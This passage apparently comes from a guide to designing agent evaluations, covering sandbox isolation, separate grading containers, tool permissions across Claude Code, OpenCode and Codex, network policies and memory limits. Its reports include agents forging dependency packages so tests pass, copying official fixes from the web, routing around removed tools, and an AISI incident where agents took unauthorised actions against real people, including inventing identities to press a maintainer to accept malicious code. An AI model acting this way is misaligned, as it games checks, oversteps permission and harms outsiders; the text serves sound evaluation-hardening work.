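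Security is a reason to use stronger isolation than the reset requires. An agent that found a flaw in the shared kernel could break out of its container and reach the host. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* provides Docker for getting started, Kubernetes (a system that manages many containers across machines) for larger environments, and virtual machines run by a program called Proxmox for high-risk tests. It treats host protection, network access and tool access as separate choices. In one set of 122 runs with seven models, AISI used virtual machines to keep the agents away from its other systems but deliberately allowed internet access.

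### Keeping the model and the grader out of the workspace

The toolkit is part of Inspect, AISI's open-source program for running evaluations. Inspect runs outside the sandbox. When a model issues a command, Inspect sends it into the sandbox and collects the output. The sandbox contains the repository and its tools, but it does not need to contain the model, the code that drives the model or the password for the model's service.

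AISI gives security as one reason for this design, because everything that happens inside the sandbox begins with a command that Inspect passes on. The design also lets an evaluator change the sandbox without rewriting the agent. It helps make comparisons fair, since the agent cannot alter its step limit or edit the log, and the evaluator can cut the workspace off from every outside address while the model keeps working. The separation is not perfect, because text from the sandbox still flows back to Inspect. AISI is considering how to respond if a future agent uses that text to attack Inspect's code.

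Many commercial scaffolds instead run inside the workspace, beside the code under repair, so the workspace needs a connection to the model's service. Installing a scaffold there also adds the programs that come with it, which can interfere with the task.

The grader needs the same kind of separation. The original SWE-bench Pro harness ran its tests in the sandbox the agent had just used. It restored the test files first, but not the programs that run them. Dan and colleagues demonstrated the weakness with a scripted agent that edited no source code. It replaced the Python program with a short script that printed "PASSED", and received full marks.

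Real agents have found related gaps. When some agents could not download a dependency, they made a fake one in a folder outside the project. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this on three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and a model called Inkling also forged packages. Their solutions passed the tests in their own sandboxes. Dan and colleagues now save only the agent's changes to the project, apply them to a fresh copy of the image and run the tests there. This leaves out the forged packages, so the solutions failed.

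A fresh grading container also removes files that an agent left behind by accident. Python keeps a compiled copy of each source file and checks the source file's size and timestamp to tell whether the copy is out of date. In some runs, an agent had set its changes aside in Git and then restored them, which left an old compiled copy that still seemed current. The grader then tested the original code instead of the repair. Deleting compiled files before grading fixes this fault, but a fresh container also prevents faults from other leftover files that nobody has anticipated.

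The method has two limits. First, an agent can put a forgery in the saved changes, for instance a large folder that imitates a missing library, and the forgery will be carried into the fresh container. Dan and colleagues therefore audit the saved changes. Second, the method assumes that the result is a set of edits. If the task is to install a program or adjust a desktop setting, the result is the changed machine, and the grader has to inspect it in place, preferably with tools that the agent could not have modified.

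*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) extends the separation from programs to data. It tests whether a model can build an agent for a business, such as one that checks invoices against contracts. During the build phase, the model questions a simulated business user and works in a Docker container with development data. The benchmark launches a second environment only after the model submits its agent. This environment has the same structure but contains evaluation data that was not available before.

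The order matters because the builder can try almost anything while it works. If the evaluation invoices were already loaded in a neighbouring container, a mistake in the network settings could let the builder read them and write the answers into its agent. Shutting down the build workspace before launching the grading environment also stops any program the builder left running before the evaluation data arrives. The shutdown also tests whether the submitted agent is complete, because an agent that depends on a file in its builder's workspace will fail, much as it would on a customer's computer.

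Srivastava and colleagues also have evidence that testing on unseen data makes a difference. In the 13 builds they followed, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own tests and used them to improve its agent. The agents gained an average of 16.9 points on those tests and 3.2 on the held-out data.

### Faults in the starting conditions

Sometimes the workspace never starts. OpenAI's tests of o3 and o4-mini omitted 23 SWE-bench Verified tasks, or 4.6% of the benchmark, which Epoch AI attributes to infrastructure problems. Suppose a model solves 334 of the other 477 tasks, or 70.0%. Its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on the missing tasks. The extremes are unlikely, but tasks with troublesome environments are not a random sample. Two models' scores on the same 477 tasks are still comparable with each other, but less so with a score on all 500.

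Other faults don't stop a run from starting but spoil it later. In the comparison of three scaffolds, Dan and colleagues found that two, Pi and OpenCode, supplied their own copy of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. The grader used a different copy. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt a component to suit the scaffold's Node, and the grader crashed when it tried to load that component, so all 13 runs counted as failures.

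The fault affected only 13 of 5,778 runs (0.2%), but these were not spread evenly across the scaffolds. The third scaffold, mini-swe-agent, lost no runs. The model Kimi K3 lost five under Pi and two under OpenCode, and it scored 1.7 points lower under Pi than under OpenCode, a gap of about 11 tasks out of 642. If all seven runs would otherwise have passed, the mismatched Node accounts for three of those 11 tasks. Dan and colleagues graded this comparison in the agents' own containers. A clean grading container would probably have prevented the crashes, because the rebuilt component would not have been carried over with the saved edits.

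Developers who test agents directly on their own machines risk many faults of this sort. Claude Code, for instance, reads standing instructions from a file in the user's home directory. If one developer's file includes an instruction to run every test before finishing, that developer is testing a different prompt from a colleague who has no such file. A saved password may give the agent access to a private package server. A personal Git setting may convert line endings, a Python package from an old project may satisfy an import that should fail, and the time zone and language depend on where the developer lives. None of this appears in the repository, so another person can copy the code exactly and still get a different result.

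A container avoids most of these differences, as long as the evaluator does not connect the host machine's home directory to it. The evaluator should start the container with an empty home directory and an explicit list of environment variables (named settings that programs read when they start). Any personal instructions that are part of the product under test should go into the image and the specification.

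A joint exercise by government institutes gives a better idea of how common environment faults can be. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by members of NAAIMES, the network whose best-practice document left out agents. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. The exercise aimed to find problems with the methods of testing agents, so the report does not name the models and treats their scores as secondary.

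The exercise had two strands. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which two models acted as agents on tasks in English and eight other languages. Two other models and human annotators judged the agents' behaviour. Some of the source datasets used a language model to imitate the tools, so the same call could return different results. The participants wrote those tools by hand instead, to avoid mixing up differences between languages with differences between tool outputs.

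The UK led the other strand, on cybersecurity. It used two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, Cybench and Intercode, in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. Two openly released models, called E and F, attempted every task ten times at a temperature of 0.7, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institutes then varied the temperature, token limit, prompts and tools one at a time.

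Each model had 790 runs, ten on each of Intercode's 79 tasks. Seah and colleagues also looked for what they call VM bugs, failures that the virtual machine or its surroundings may have affected. They searched the records for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout" and found possible bugs in 40% of Model F's failed runs and 13% of Model E's.

Those percentages do not show how many failures the machines caused. An agent can run out of time because it started a hopeless calculation, or find a file missing and still reach the answer another way. Both models had the same environment, so the threefold difference presumably reflects what each one tried to do. Seah and colleagues say that the affected tasks were still solvable by other strategies, but that the faults may have lowered the success rates. If so, they did not necessarily lower both models' rates equally.

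The causes of failure are clearer for two of the tasks. On Task 7, both models failed all ten times. In the run that the team examined, the agent could not download a file because the machine could not find the server's address, although a person could open the same file in an ordinary browser. The instruction for Task 79 called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues recommend excluding results affected by mistakes in the prompt, and considering exclusion when agents repeatedly encounter VM bugs on a task and fail. An evaluator who does this should drop the whole task for every model, because removing only the failed runs would leave the lucky successes in the average.

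Faults can also help the agent. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network built for testing attacks. With their safeguards disabled, both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The agents started on a separate machine with access to the network but no login details. They were supposed to compromise the company's outward-facing computers before they could reach its protected internal services.

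A mistake in the range's router let them skip that step. According to the institute's technical report, quoted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the error allowed the model to "spoof connections originating from within the range". The agents could then reach internal services and the servers that control logins directly from their starting machine. The method of isolation also made the target weaker. A Windows security feature that protects login details worked badly on a virtual machine running inside another virtual machine, so AISI had switched it off.

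The router error weakens the claim that the models could have broken in from the intended starting position. It weakens the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol less if, as seems likely, that model had the same shortcut and still failed. The successful models did have to overcome hardened services further in, and Zorz reports that they built their own tools and devised new techniques to do so. Only a run with a corrected router can show whether they would also have got past the outward-facing computers. Resetting the range more often would not have exposed the mistake, because each reset would have restored the faulty router.

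## Setting tool permissions and network access

The specification for the date task gives the agent a shell, a file editor and a way to submit its work, and blocks the workspace from reaching any outside address. An evaluator can enforce rules like these in several places, and an agent blocked in one can often get the same result through another.

### The three levels of tool permission

A tool permission can apply at three levels:

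- The tool list is what the scaffold offers the model. A model that sees no description of a web-search tool will usually not ask for one.
- The approval rules decide what happens when the model requests an action. The scaffold may run it, refuse it or ask a person.
- The environment determines what a command can do once it is running. That depends on the installed programs, the rights of the user account and the network.

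Removing web search from the tool list doesn't keep the agent on the date task offline, because the agent can still download a page from the shell. If an approval rule forbids the usual download programs, the agent can write a Python script to download the page, and the scaffold receives only a request to run Python. Disconnecting the container from the network blocks both methods. The agent may still have web search, though, because some model companies run it on their own servers and the date task's scaffold contacts the model from outside the workspace. The evaluator has to switch off that search separately.

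*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Code repaired a security flaw in the Go package xz with its default web tools enabled. The agent's first four actions after reading the bug description were web fetches, and the fourth retrieved the official fix. Its repair passed both the exploit test and the project developers' own test. One run does not show how often this happens, but an agent with web access could do the same in any benchmark built from public bugs. Le and colleagues now disable Claude Code's two web tools, but warn that this is not enough while the agent still has a shell.

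Evaluators sometimes knowingly leave agents connected to the internet. In pilot runs for *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), which tested agents on SAT problems (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula), agents with internet access kept picking up information about the withheld validation problems, which came from a public database. The researchers wanted agents to be able to install packages, so they left the network connected. They instead removed the search tool, told the agents not to use the internet and checked the runs afterwards. They concede that enforcing isolation in the sandbox would have been more robust.

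File access needs to be restricted as carefully as network access. In an early version of Le and colleagues' harness, the agent ran as root, the account with unrestricted rights, and was told to look in a certain folder for build instructions. That folder also held the official fix and the hidden tests. When the team recreated this setup with a bug in the PHP language, the agent's first six actions were all in that folder, and its edits matched the official fix word for word. A stricter prompt would have been a poor remedy, because the agent had followed its instructions. The team now gives the agent a separate folder containing only what it may see.

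Permission checks can slow a run even when the scaffold approves everything. Le and colleagues noticed that commands which took under a second by hand were taking about two minutes in Claude Code. Before running each shell command, the scaffold sent it to a second, smaller model for a safety check. The team's setup had no route to that model, so each request failed after about 120 seconds, and Claude Code then ran the command anyway. The agent's own record showed none of this. The delay was worst on large projects that needed many commands. An evaluator could easily have attributed the resulting timeouts to the model being tested.

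### One permission in three scaffolds

Each scaffold has its own approval rules, so the same sentence in a run specification can produce different restrictions under different scaffolds. For example, an evaluator might write, "The agent may use GitHub's command-line program and no other shell command." The program agent-exam can run one test under several coding agents, and its *Evals that touch the network* explains how to set up roughly this permission in Claude Code, OpenCode (an open-source agent) and Codex CLI (OpenAI's command-line coding agent).

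| Scaffold | What the evaluator sets | What happens when nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A list of approved command patterns | GitHub's program runs; other shell commands do not |
| OpenCode | "Ask" for every shell command, with an exception for GitHub's program | GitHub's program runs; "ask" becomes a refusal because nobody can answer |
| Codex CLI | Network access for the whole sandbox | Every command runs, and any of them can use the network |

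The Codex setting is much broader than the sentence in the specification. OpenAI's documentation describes a sandbox mode, which limits what a command can technically do, and an approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask. With agent-exam, Codex never asks, so only the sandbox confines it. The network is off by default, and if an evaluator forgets to turn it on, GitHub's program will start but its requests will fail without any prompt. OpenAI also provides rules that allow, require approval for, or forbid commands based on their opening words, but these rules govern commands that run outside the sandbox.

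Permission rules copied exactly from OpenCode to Claude Code can behave differently. In OpenCode, the exception for GitHub's program overrides the general "ask" rule, so the program runs without a prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. It would therefore ask about GitHub's program too, because the general rule matches before the exception.

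The meaning of a rule can also change within one scaffold. Claude Code's optional sandbox has a mode that automatically approves shell commands that can run inside it. In that mode, according to Anthropic, "ask" rules apply only to commands that the sandbox cannot handle, such as those that need an address not on the approved list. According to the University of Vermont's *claude code permissions sandboxing*, Claude Code checks permission rules itself before a tool runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox's file limits on shell commands and everything they start. Those file limits do not cover Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files, so an evaluator who hides the answer key from the shell needs a separate rule to hide it from that tool.

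Passwords and access tokens also work as permissions. In agent-exam, each run inherits the evaluator's environment variables unless the evaluator removes them. An agent allowed to use GitHub's program might therefore act with the evaluator's account and see private projects that an agent run by a colleague could not.

For a product claim, the evaluator can avoid many of these differences by enforcing the common limits in the environment. For example, a firewall outside the container applies the same limits to Claude Code and Codex. Each scaffold's own rules must then be loose enough to add no further limits, which is reasonable only if the container confines the agent. The evaluator can check both conditions with a short test in every scaffold that tries to read a forbidden file, install a package and open an outside page through each available tool. Readers can learn more from the results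 of this test than from the written rules.

### Removing a tool but leaving the program

In the cybersecurity strand of the joint exercise by government institutes, Models E and F normally had one tool for running Python scripts and another for running commands in Bash, a common shell. Seah and colleagues report an experiment on Cybench and Intercode in which the institutes removed either the Python tool or the Bash tool from the tool list but left both programs installed. The prompts still described the missing tool as available.

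Both models found simple ways to work around the missing tools. They started Python from the shell when they lacked the Python tool, and ran shell commands from Python scripts when they lacked the Bash tools. Without Bash, Model F also used its text editor nearly twice as often as before, and Model E seven times as often. Sometimes the models called the missing tools anyway, probably because the prompt mentioned them.

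Success rates fell slightly when a tool was removed. Model E's fell most without Bash tools, while Model F's fell by a similar amount whichever tool was missing. Removing either tool had no significant effect in the exercise's statistical model, which estimated the effects of several settings together. With only two models and wide confidence intervals, the exercise could have missed a modest effect.

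Token use rose far more. On Intercode, removing the Python tool added 604 million tokens for Model E and 372 million for Model F, which Seah and colleagues describe as 13-fold and 120-fold increases. Each model had 790 runs, so the average increase per run was about 765,000 tokens for Model E and 471,000 for Model F.

The multiples are hard to reconcile with the exercise's other figures. If 372 million extra tokens were a 120-fold increase, Model F would normally have used only about 3 million tokens on all 790 runs combined. Two runs that reached the 2.5-million-token limit would exceed that total, and Model F reached the limit about 4% of the time on Intercode. The increase was clearly large, but its exact size is uncertain.

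Success probably held up because the token limit was generous. Under the date task's limit of 400,000 tokens per run, an agent that needed several hundred thousand extra would often run out. An evaluator who looked only at success rates in the joint exercise would conclude that the missing tool hardly mattered, but those rates might fall sharply under a tighter limit.

The experiment also doesn't show how well either model can manage without Python, since neither had to. Seah and colleagues suggest uninstalling Python completely in future tests or stopping Python scripts from running shell commands.

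### Four network policies

Network access raises the same problem on a larger scale, because an agent can use a single open connection to get tools, documentation and the finished answer. Most evaluators choose one of four policies.

| Network policy | What a score measures | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Work with the contents of the workspace and what the model already knows | The task needs a download that the evaluator overlooked |
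| Approved addresses only | The same, plus the ability to fetch permitted packages or data | An approved site also holds the answer, or a necessary site is missing from the list |
| Frozen copies of pages | Finding and using information in a fixed collection | The collection lacks evidence, is unrealistically clean or goes out of date |
| Open web | Finding and using information as the web stood on the dates of the runs | Answers leak, pages change or block the agent, or the agent affects outsiders |

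Blocking all access is the easiest policy to enforce and repeat, but it can make a task harder than the evaluator intended. Seah and colleagues used a language model to scan the Intercode records, and it flagged failures of internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks (those in which fewer than half the attempts had succeeded) and in very few easy ones. The failed connections may have made the tasks hard, or agents that were already stuck may have tried the internet as a last resort.

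Allowing access to a short list of addresses lets agents install missing packages. Cursor, a coding software company whose audit found agents copying fixes from repository histories, used this method for its stricter tests. Jain describes sending all traffic through a program called a proxy, which blocked everything except requests to certain package registries (the public stores from which programs install packages). He calls this a "best-effort control" with good reason, because if the date-parsing project publishes its releases on an approved registry, the agent can download the next version and read the fix there. A private copy of the registry that contains nothing newer than the task would prevent this.

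Few of the 13 benchmarks that Le and colleagues surveyed enforced an access policy of their own. Five were for language-model agents. Two of these kept the agent offline by restricting its actions, but none of the five blocked the network itself. The SWE-bench benchmarks leave the policy to the scaffold the evaluator chooses, so published scores on the same tasks may come from different policies.

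### What happened when Cursor closed the routes to the answer

Jain's audit suggests how much an open network can matter. Claude Opus 4.8 was run 731 times on SWE-bench Pro at the maximum reasoning setting. The auditing model classified 57% of these runs as cases where the agent found the merged fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost verbatim. The repository's history accounted for only the 9% mentioned earlier. Among successful runs, the auditing model classified 63% as having retrieved the fix instead of working it out. One agent found a copy of a SWE-bench task online with its hidden tests and reference solution.

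Cursor then reran the benchmark in a strict version of its harness, with the later history removed and the network limited to package registries. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Cursor made the same comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual:

| Model and reasoning setting | Standard score (%) | Strict score (%) | Drop (points) |
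|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, maximum | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.8, low | 79.51 | 74.36 | 5.2 |
| Opus 4.7, maximum | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |

The strict conditions changed how the models compared, as well as their scores. At the maximum setting, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.7 by 6.4 points in the standard harness and by 1.6 in the strict one. Composer 2.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 in the standard harness, but lower than all three in the strict one. Jain concludes that newer and more sophisticated models retrieve answers far more often. The Claude results fit that conclusion, but he notes that the GPT models show no such increase.

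The 63% of audited runs that retrieved the fix did not necessarily need it. If the audited runs are typical of those behind the 87.1% score, runs that retrieved the fix contributed about 55 of those 87 points. Closing the routes lowered the score by only 14.1 points, so the agent still solved about three-quarters of those tasks. It may have been able to work out the repairs all along, or it may have remembered some from training or found a route that remained open.

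Cursor blocked access to the history and the web together, so the experiment does not separate their effects. The auditor's counts suggest that the web mattered more, but lookup counts cannot be converted into points. The strict harness also blocked documentation and other pages that a programmer might legitimately consult, which could explain some of the drop. The size of the gap also depends on the prompt, because agents tried to retrieve answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

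Cursor also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a model that competes with the others it tested, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. However, Cursor's model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, and the company says it no longer treats the standard score as reliable for that model. The result would be more reliable if an outside group repeated the test, closing each route separately.

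By contrast, web search made little difference on tasks whose answers are not online. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) sets 26 long engineering problems, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, and includes a task only if adapting published work leaves substantial engineering to do. Agents could search a copy of the web dated 1 October 2026, but they could not download code, data or packages. Five models attempted every task with and without search. Search raised the mean reward by 0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.011 to 0.018), on a scale where 1 is the estimated ceiling.

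Agents had used the search in only 13% of runs, so Cole and colleagues also told two models to research earlier work before writing any code. On five tasks, 79 of 80 such runs included a search, and they scored the same on average as runs with the same instruction but no web access. A ban on downloads may have made the search less useful, and the search used a snapshot rather than the live web. Even so, the comparison with Cursor's results suggests that an evaluator can reduce the problem by choosing tasks without a public answer. This takes more work than blocking a connection, but it lets the agent keep its normal tools.

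### Live pages and frozen copies

An evaluator cannot simply disconnect an agent from the network when its task is to search the web. Zhu, Li and colleagues used UniACE to compare live pages with saved ones on the benchmarks BFCL Web Search, whose questions take several searches to answer, and MultiAgentBench, in whose research part several agents work together.

| Benchmark and model | Live web (%) | Frozen pages (%) | Difference (points) |
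|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Web Search, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5 | 59.0 | +34.5 |
| BFCL Web Search, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 71.0 | 78.5 | +7.5 |
| MultiAgentBench Research, Llama-3.1-70B | 26.3 | 33.3 | +7.0 |
| MultiAgentBench Research, GPT-4o-mini | 30.6 | 68.3 | +37.7 |

All four scores were higher on frozen pages, but by very different amounts. The two models on MultiAgentBench were about 4 points apart on the live web and 35 points apart on frozen pages, so the two columns give quite different impressions of how the models compare.

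The records show that live searches went wrong in several ways. Some reference pages had disappeared after a site was updated. Some sites detected an automated visitor and returned either nothing or garbled text. Search results showed outdated extracts, or ranked pages in an order that no longer led to the expected source. Other pages had so many advertisements and menus that they used up the agent's token budget. Qwen3 took an average of 4.3 steps in both conditions but read about 127,000 tokens per task on the live web and 17,000 on the saved pages.

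Qwen3 scored 34.5 points higher on frozen pages than on the live web, but Zhu, Li and colleagues do not attribute the whole gain to stability, because freezing the pages changed more than that. They built the frozen collection by downloading the reference sources supplied with each benchmark, and people then checked the text. An agent working offline therefore searched a cleaner collection assembled from the right pages, so some of the gain must come from having fewer chances to go wrong. To isolate the effect of instability, an evaluator would need to save everything the live search could have returned, including advertisements, and run the agent on that.

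A shared search tool is not enough to make live runs comparable. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) gives all agents the same three tools for searching, opening pages and reading PDFs, and switches off the search built into each scaffold. But Zhu, Sun and colleagues point out that two agents can send the same query through the same tool on different days and receive different evidence.

### BrowseComp-Plus and its fixed collection

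*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a carefully documented example of the frozen design. It is based on BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions whose short answers are easy to check but hard to find. BrowseComp doesn't supply any pages, so every agent uses whatever its search service returns that day. *BrowseComp-Plus* replaces the live web with 100,195 saved documents.

The team first gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to find pages supporting every clue. The model produced no usable evidence for 124 questions, and the team dropped another 137 because it could not download at least one of the cited pages. Student annotators then checked that the documents supported each clue and together answered the whole question. When the documents fell short, the annotators searched for more evidence. After more than 400 hours of work, 830 questions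 remained.

A collection of only supporting pages would have been too easy to search. Chen and colleagues therefore had another model split each question into about seven simpler ones. They searched Google for these and saved the results as distractors. The collection averages about six supporting documents and 76 misleading ones per question.

Because the documents were fixed, the researchers could change only the search engine. They compared BM25, a long-established method that matches words, with a neural method that compares meanings.

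| Model | Accuracy with BM25 (%) | Accuracy with the neural method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |

The search engine added 14 to 21 points to the scores of these 2025 models, which also made slightly fewer searches. An evaluator comparing two products on the live web could not tell how much of such a gap came from the model and how much from the search service.

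The fixed collection has drawbacks. Chen and colleagues lost 436 of the original questions, about a third, and were more likely to keep a question if o3 or a student could find its evidence. The search tool also showed only the first 512 tokens of each document. For 13.5% of the questions, that cut removed the answer from every document the annotators had marked as containing it. The team also built the whole collection around the questions, so even the distractors are about similar subjects.

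Later work addresses that last objection. *CORE* (November 2026), a study of search agents, uses all 830 questions with the original collection and also tests searching for their answers in ClimbMix, a set of 553 million web documents that other researchers assembled for unrelated purposes. Searching ClimbMix is closer to searching the real web, and the evaluator can still repeat the search exactly.

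A frozen collection of web pages cannot show how an agent copes with a page that has moved or a site that blocks it. Zhu, Sun and colleagues suggest a robustness study that tests one agent on the live web and on snapshots from several dates. This would show whether a ranking holds as the web changes, which a single snapshot cannot show.

### When open access is part of the job

Some tasks mainly involve finding current information. The tasks in *EverydayBench* (2026) include filling in an insurance website's form to get a quote, and classifying a product for import by comparing the tariff schedule, a customs ruling and official trade guidance. An agent could not do the first without a live connection. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) calls a blanket ban on network access "inappropriate when live lookup is part of the task". It recommends limiting access to approved addresses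 for self-contained tasks. For tasks on the live web, it asks evaluators to date each task and record the pages the agent retrieved.

An evaluator can also set network access task by task. In *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks, 196 tasks run without a network and 24 have one because they need retrieval or recent information. The agent cannot change this setting. *SQBench* reports that its runs took place between 2 and 18 July 2026, because the live pages can change. If a team repeats the benchmark next year, the web will have changed for the 24 connected tasks, but results on the other 196 will still be comparable.

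"Open access" can cover several arrangements, including a search tool alone or full control of a browser. *EverydayBench* compared these two on 25 tasks, using one agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. With browser control, the agent began to sort tables, apply filters and change site settings, but it passed eight tasks (32.0%) either way. With so few tasks, the test could easily have missed a useful gain, and the pass rate doesn't show whether the agent passed the same eight tasks both times.

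AISI, the UK institute, also left the internet open in its tests of hacking ability for the sake of realism. Human attackers can look things up and download tools, so a sealed test might underestimate what a model could help them do. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in July 2026, agents in ten of the 122 runs mentioned earlier took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

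The agents used a connection that the evaluators had given them, without breaking out of their virtual machines, and nobody had told them not to use it in this way. AISI had also disabled the developers' safeguards against misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. The frequency of this behavior is therefore a poor guide to how often it would occur in ordinary use. The runs still show that an open connection can put outsiders at risk as well as affect the score. The instructions left for later agents, mentioned earlier, also came from these runs.

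AISI announced in August that internet access must now be "actively justified rather than a default". It already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is adding them to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block actions during a run. The institute still wants these tests to be realistic, so evaluators can request a connection, but they must explain what the agent needs it for.

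## Setting limits on memory, time, steps and tokens

The date task's specification caps the memory, time, steps and tokens that each run may use. Without caps, one stuck agent could occupy a machine for days and run up a large bill. But every cap stops some runs that would have succeeded, and affects some agents more than others.

Much of the evidence comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling old programs and training small models. Its maintainers set separate limits for each task. *A²E* (2026), which describes a system for auditing agents, reports that version 2.1 allows agents 600 to 12,000 seconds, 2 to 8 GB of memory and one to four processor cores.

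### Why a brief spike can end a run

A container runtime, the program that starts and supervises containers, has two main memory settings. The guaranteed allocation is the amount the runtime reserves for a container before the run begins. The hard limit is the level at which the operating system starts killing the container's processes. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a third setting in Linux, a soft limit at which the system slows the container and tries to recover memory without killing anything.

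Suppose a task's specification allots 4 GB, and the evaluator sets both the guarantee and the hard limit to 4 GB. The agent installs a package, and the installation needs 4.6 GB for about a second before dropping back to 1 GB. The system kills the installation as soon as it needs more than 4 GB, even if the run's average use is well below that. If the hard limit were 12 GB, the installation would finish, provided the machine had 0.6 GB to spare. It usually would, because other containers rarely use their whole reservation at the same time. Raising both settings to 5 GB would also work, but a 64 GB machine could then hold only 12 runs instead of 16.

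When a container exceeds its memory limit, Linux can kill a single process or, with a further setting, everything in the container. If it kills only a package installer, the agent reads an error message and may try a smaller package, but killing everything ends the run.

Agents routinely produce such spikes. Zheng and colleagues measured memory once a second during 144 runs of Claude Code on software repairs, with no limits set. The scaffold used about 185 MB while it waited for the model. Running tests or installing packages raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, typically for a second or two. The most extreme run averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB, or 15.4 times the average. A hard limit based on average use would therefore kill many healthy runs.

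A processor limit slows a container instead of killing it, so its effect usually appears later as a timeout. It can also interact with memory, because some programs start one worker for every core they detect. Dan and colleagues found that a test runner started up to 128 workers on small test files and crashed before running any tests, so they capped it at four workers.

### How extra memory changed scores

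Anthropic began investigating memory when its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in its computing cluster, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The cluster treated each task's recommended resources as both the guaranteed amount and the hard limit, whereas the leaderboard's provider let containers exceed them temporarily.

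Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement (1x) to no cap, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks.

| Hard limit, relative to the recommended resources | Infrastructure failures | Change in score from 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | Within noise (p = 0.40) |
| Uncapped | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Up to about 3x, the extra memory mainly prevented crashes. The score barely changed because most of the runs that crashed at 1x would have failed the task even without crashing. Between 3x and uncapped, the crash rate fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Fewer crashes cannot account for all of that rise, so the extra memory must also have let the agent solve tasks it had previously failed.

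In the task bn-fit-modify, for example, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a model of how several variables depend on one another. Some AI models first install standard Python data-science packages. With a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's built-in library, which needs little memory. A tight limit therefore favours the second approach, while a loose one allows both. Anthropic considers both abilities legitimate to test, but readers cannot tell from a single score which one the evaluator measured.

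The extra headroom at 3x may still have affected scores. If the total gain was 6 points and almost 4 came after 3x, about 2 came before it. Chance could easily produce a gain of that size, but so could a small real effect. Anthropic saw effects in the same direction, though of varying sizes, in its other models, and has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic varied the memory on 227 problems, with 10 samples of each, and the score was 1.54 points higher at 5x than at 1x. Repairing an existing project usually takes less memory than the heavier Terminal-Bench jobs do.

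### Calibrating the hard limit

Anthropic recommends setting the guarantee and the hard limit separately, far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. An evaluator could find such a band as follows:

1. Measure what the reference solution and the grader need, and set the guarantee comfortably above it. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, used a margin of at least 1.5 times when they repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0 to make version 2.1.
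2. Before running anything, list the hard limits to try, such as 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5 times the guarantee and no limit. Write down the largest change in score that would be acceptable.
3. Run the same model, scaffold and tasks several times at each setting. Alternate between settings so that a slow evening affects them all.
4. Record the score and the share of infrastructure failures at each setting.
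5. Choose a hard limit at which failures have clearly fallen but the score is still within the accepted distance of the score at 1x.
6. Repeat the lowest and the chosen settings with a model that tends to use heavier tools, then publish both limits and the results.

With too few runs, almost any setting will appear to pass step 5. The standard deviation in the earlier example was 1.5 points per pass, so the difference between two single passes has a 95% margin of about ±4.2 points, and a real gain of 3 points would look like noise. Running five passes at each setting reduces the margin to about ±1.9 points (1.96 × 1.5 × √(2/5)).

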